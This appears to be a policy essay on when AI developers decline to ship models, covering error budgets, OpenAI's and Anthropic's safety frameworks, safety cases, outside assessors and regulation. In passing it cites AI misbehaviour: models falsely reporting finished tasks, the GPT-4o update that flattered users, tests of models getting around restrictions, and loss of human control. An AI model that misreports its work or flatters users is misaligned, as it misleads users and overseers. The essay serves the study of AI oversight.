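Google Cloud gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target where ordinary faults already use half the error budget. A release that broke the whole service would use up the rest of the month's budget in about 22 minutes, while one that broke a tenth of requests would take about three and a half hours. If the budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, the engineers responsible for reliability can block further releases.

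Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* stops all but the most urgent changes when a service has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks. It describes the halt as "permission to focus exclusively on reliability" rather than a punishment. Agreeing to the rule in advance makes stopping easier, because nobody has to persuade colleagues that a particular release is dangerous or take the blame for holding it back.

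Stopping releases also has a drawback. If developers keep writing new features during a freeze, the changes pile up, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases is then almost inevitable. Most of those changes ship eventually, so a freeze usually delays changes rather than cancels them. An AI model becomes outdated faster, and by the end of a long freeze the developer may have a better candidate and never release the one it held back.

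An AI developer could set a limit on how often its model makes an error that can be counted, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. If the current model made that error in more than one in 1,000 user tasks over a month, the developer would release only fixes until the rate fell. This rule would suit frequent, minor errors but would make no sense for disasters, because even one is unacceptable.

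### Harms that the rules don't measure

All these rules protect users only from harms that somebody has chosen to measure. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that Seldonian algorithms can't prevent unwanted behaviour that their user never considered. ChatGPT ran normally after OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, so the update would have used none of an error budget for downtime. A rule that required better user ratings would probably have allowed it too.

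Adding tests helps, but it also makes it harder for a good candidate to pass. Suppose a developer tests for ten harms, and each test wrongly fails 10% of harmless candidates. If the errors are unrelated, a harmless candidate has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The developer can reduce these errors with larger tests, or ask people to examine each failure. But if those people can overrule a failed test, the pressures the rule was meant to resist can return.

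A strict rule can also encourage engineers to train for the test, which, as Barez warned, may leave the cause of a problem in place. Keeping some prompts secret from the people who train the model makes this harder, but it can't reveal a harm that none of the prompts trigger. A developer could therefore let a failed test block a release automatically and also allow experienced testers to stop a candidate that passed every test.

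## What AI developers' written procedures say about not shipping

AI developers' written rules for releasing a model are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve of them.

A decision not to ship can turn on who has to justify the release, what happens if evidence is missing or reviewers disagree, who can stop the release, and whether anyone records or publishes a refusal. OpenAI addresses these questions in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own standards, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with laws in California and the EU.

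| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case? | Staff report on the model's abilities and safeguards | OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable |
| What if evidence is missing? | An advisory group can ask for more | OpenAI has treated a model as dangerous when it couldn't rule that out |
| What if reviewers disagree? | The group's chair settles its advice, which the chief executive can reject | Same |
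| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive or a delegate, and the board | Same |
| Does anyone record or publish a refusal? | OpenAI records the group's advice internally, but promises to publish its reasons only for major releases | OpenAI publishes its assessment when a model launches |

### How OpenAI reviews dangerous abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

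Staff first run automated tests. OpenAI has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. If the group concludes that the model has reached a threshold, it reviews a second report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

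That list does not include recommending that OpenAI keep the current model. The group must also try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible when a small repair would make a model safe, but it steers reviewers towards a delay or a restricted release. Someone who thinks the candidate isn't worth repairing has to argue for an option that isn't on the list.

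The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group. That person also appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. The chair could therefore overrule a member who opposes a release, and the chief executive could overrule the chair.

OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective right to approve the company's actions, including a power to halt releases. When directors decide about safety, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's power to halt releases is formal, and it can use that power only if it hears about a doubtful release in time.

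Who writes the reports also matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times claim that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Specialists inside larger teams may understand the models better but may also find it harder to object to their colleagues' launch.

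### Missing evidence

The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also covers manipulation of the public and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is too high, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must write down why. This resembles the written justifications that reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, but OpenAI must also list the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons would no longer hold. For example, if OpenAI accepts a risk because a filter blocks dangerous requests, and users then find a way around the filter, OpenAI needs to reconsider the release by its own written reasoning.

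GPT-6 Astra is an example of how OpenAI acts when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described only a partial halt. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold, but some training and testing already met the stricter security requirements.

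By September 1, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra was Critical. The company had treated missing evidence as a reason for caution, which delayed the model but didn't lead to a decision not to ship, because stronger safeguards could address the concern.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI described its current procedure on November 18, 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains the three stages:

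1. **Research.** Staff train and test the model in isolated computer systems.
2. **Staff use.** Employees use it for real work. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions, and replays past coding tasks to see how it behaves.
3. **Release.** OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews any alerts from the period of staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

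OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research, and continues to monitor its models in the later stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, and the board committee oversees it. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI can stop the training or withhold the release. Its written procedure comes no closer than this to a decision not to ship, and withholding a release could also mean delaying it.

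Staff use can expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. A developer can stop more easily at this stage because customers don't yet have the model and may not be expecting it. But employees who rely on a new model may become its strongest supporters.

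### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

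Suppose OpenAI's model blocks 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. A determined attacker will use the rival's model. OpenAI's stricter filter now prevents less harm, but it still turns away some scientists with legitimate questions. Relaxing the filter might help those scientists without helping the attacker much.

The clause could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If four other companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above 60%. Each might correctly judge that its own change added little risk, even though the changes together could add a lot. Careless attackers may also use whichever chatbot they already have, so OpenAI's filter could still stop some of them. The requirement to announce the change is valuable because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

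The clause covers only the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks, so the company can't use it to justify releasing a less honest chatbot because a rival has done so.

### Safety cases

A stricter approach is to require a *safety case* before each release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety cases.

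Suppose a developer wants to show that a coding assistant won't permanently destroy a customer's files. It might argue that the assistant asks before deleting anything, that other software blocks changes to protected folders, and that backups allow recovery. If each protection fails once in 100 dangerous attempts and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three through the same flaw, the true rate is a thousand times higher. A reviewer should therefore examine both the test results for each protection and how the protections depend on each other.

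A required safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to ship, as does a rule that keeps the old version by default.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026, the day it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines call for structured safety documents before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models, and describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". They concern training, so they don't require a safety case for each release.

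Even a sound safety case wouldn't show that a candidate is better than the current model. For example, a developer might accept a model that falsely reports finishing its work in up to one of every 10,000 tasks. If the current model does this once in 50,000 tasks and the candidate once in 12,000, the candidate passes even though it makes false reports about four times as often.

### Anthropic's policy

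Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a voluntary framework". In February 2026 the company weakened its earlier promise to pause training. It still publishes the policy, and has a separate policy for reporting breaches that protects people from retaliation. It has kept revising the rules, with new versions taking effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8. Frequent revision keeps a policy up to date but also makes it easier to change a rule that has become inconvenient.

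Since February, Anthropic has published safety goals with target dates. One goal, in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to get better at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aimed for its in-house method to match, by January 2027, the combined results of the hundreds of people in its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic reported reaching the goal in October 2026. Outsiders can follow progress on goals like this, but the goals don't specify when a reviewer should withhold a model.

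Anthropic also plans a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks rules against dangerous releases may need to be combined with rules on the pace of research.

A company with weaker written commitments can still choose caution. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to develop new protections, though it still intends to release the model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as willing to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause applied to the general release of new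 advanced models.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That may encourage executives who fear that investors will punish any delay, but one day's share price is weak evidence. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the new model was unusually powerful, and they might react differently if a company dropped a model because it was no better than the previous one.

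### Updates that are merely no better

The written rules barely cover most routine updates. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release, but it generally reviews an incremental update only if the model's abilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI issued this version of the framework nine days before it began releasing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The framework could hardly have stopped that update, because flattery is not one of the abilities it covers.

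The Frontier Governance Framework allows for lighter testing when OpenAI updates a model. The framework's definition of severe harm suits a single disaster better than many small mistakes. If an update gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people, it might contribute to more than 50 deaths over several months without any one incident coming close to that number.

A candidate that passes every safety test may still be worse than the current model at French or at reporting its work. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to approve each model's behaviour before launch, which covers more of these faults. But neither that promise nor the two frameworks require a candidate to be better than the model it would replace.

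OpenAI's public records also mostly cover what it ships. Its *Safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, published on October 26, 2026. Such documents give outsiders something to examine after even a modest release. If OpenAI decides not to release a model that the advisory group has reviewed, employees can ask for a summary of the tests and the group's recommendation, but the company has made no similar promise to the public.

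### What outsiders can stop

Outside organisations and governments have some influence over releases, but few of them can block one:

| Outside check | What it involves | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Examining safety work and publishing findings | No |
| The US government's request on GPT-5.6 | Asking OpenAI to begin with selected users | Only with OpenAI's agreement |
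| EU AI Act | Evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining companies | Yes, in the EU |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Requiring safety frameworks, incident reports or audits | Not directly |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

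Critics think OpenAI's assessors have too little access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. These limits could matter a great deal in a case like the April 2025 update, where an assessor who saw only the test scores would have missed the main warning, which came from a few uneasy testers.

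OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they could ask to speak to more employees. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had earlier set out principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A waiting period can stop attackers from exploiting a new weakness. But if an assessor finds a fault ten days before a launch and must wait 30 days to publish, customers will have used the model for 20 days before they learn of the fault.

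Assessors can still influence decisions through what they publish. According to NPR, a METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development led to calls for new regulation. An executive who knows outsiders will examine a release may also take internal objections more seriously.

The US government influenced the release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to begin with selected partners, but did not block it. A request can work quickly and needs no new law, but the developer may refuse. A company that depends on government contracts might also find it hard to refuse a request made for political reasons.

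The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A developer could still offer a restricted model outside the EU, though a large developer would hesitate to lose so many customers.

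US state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require frameworks and will give developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws could affect a release indirectly, because a company that ignored its own published framework would have to explain itself.

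In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules could help with the most dangerous models but, like the companies' own frameworks, might not apply to an ordinary update.

### A compulsory wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could also block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

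David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic can pay for lawyers and evaluators, and withstand a 90-day wait, more easily than a start-up can, so the law might protect it from new competitors. But a wait that applied only after a large advance would fall mainly on the leading companies, and a smaller company could use the time to catch up, so the objection is stronger against the paperwork than against the wait.

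The wait applies to using the model to build its successor, so it would not necessarily delay a release to users, but it could still change the decision to ship by making successors arrive later. In the earlier example, a candidate that gained 1 unit a day was worth 54 units if its successor was due in 60 days and the developer could find and reverse a hidden harm in three days. If the successor arrived 60 days later, the candidate would be worth 114 units, so declining a good candidate would give up about twice as much. But if the harm went unnoticed until the successor arrived, the expected loss from shipping would also double, from 60 units to 120.
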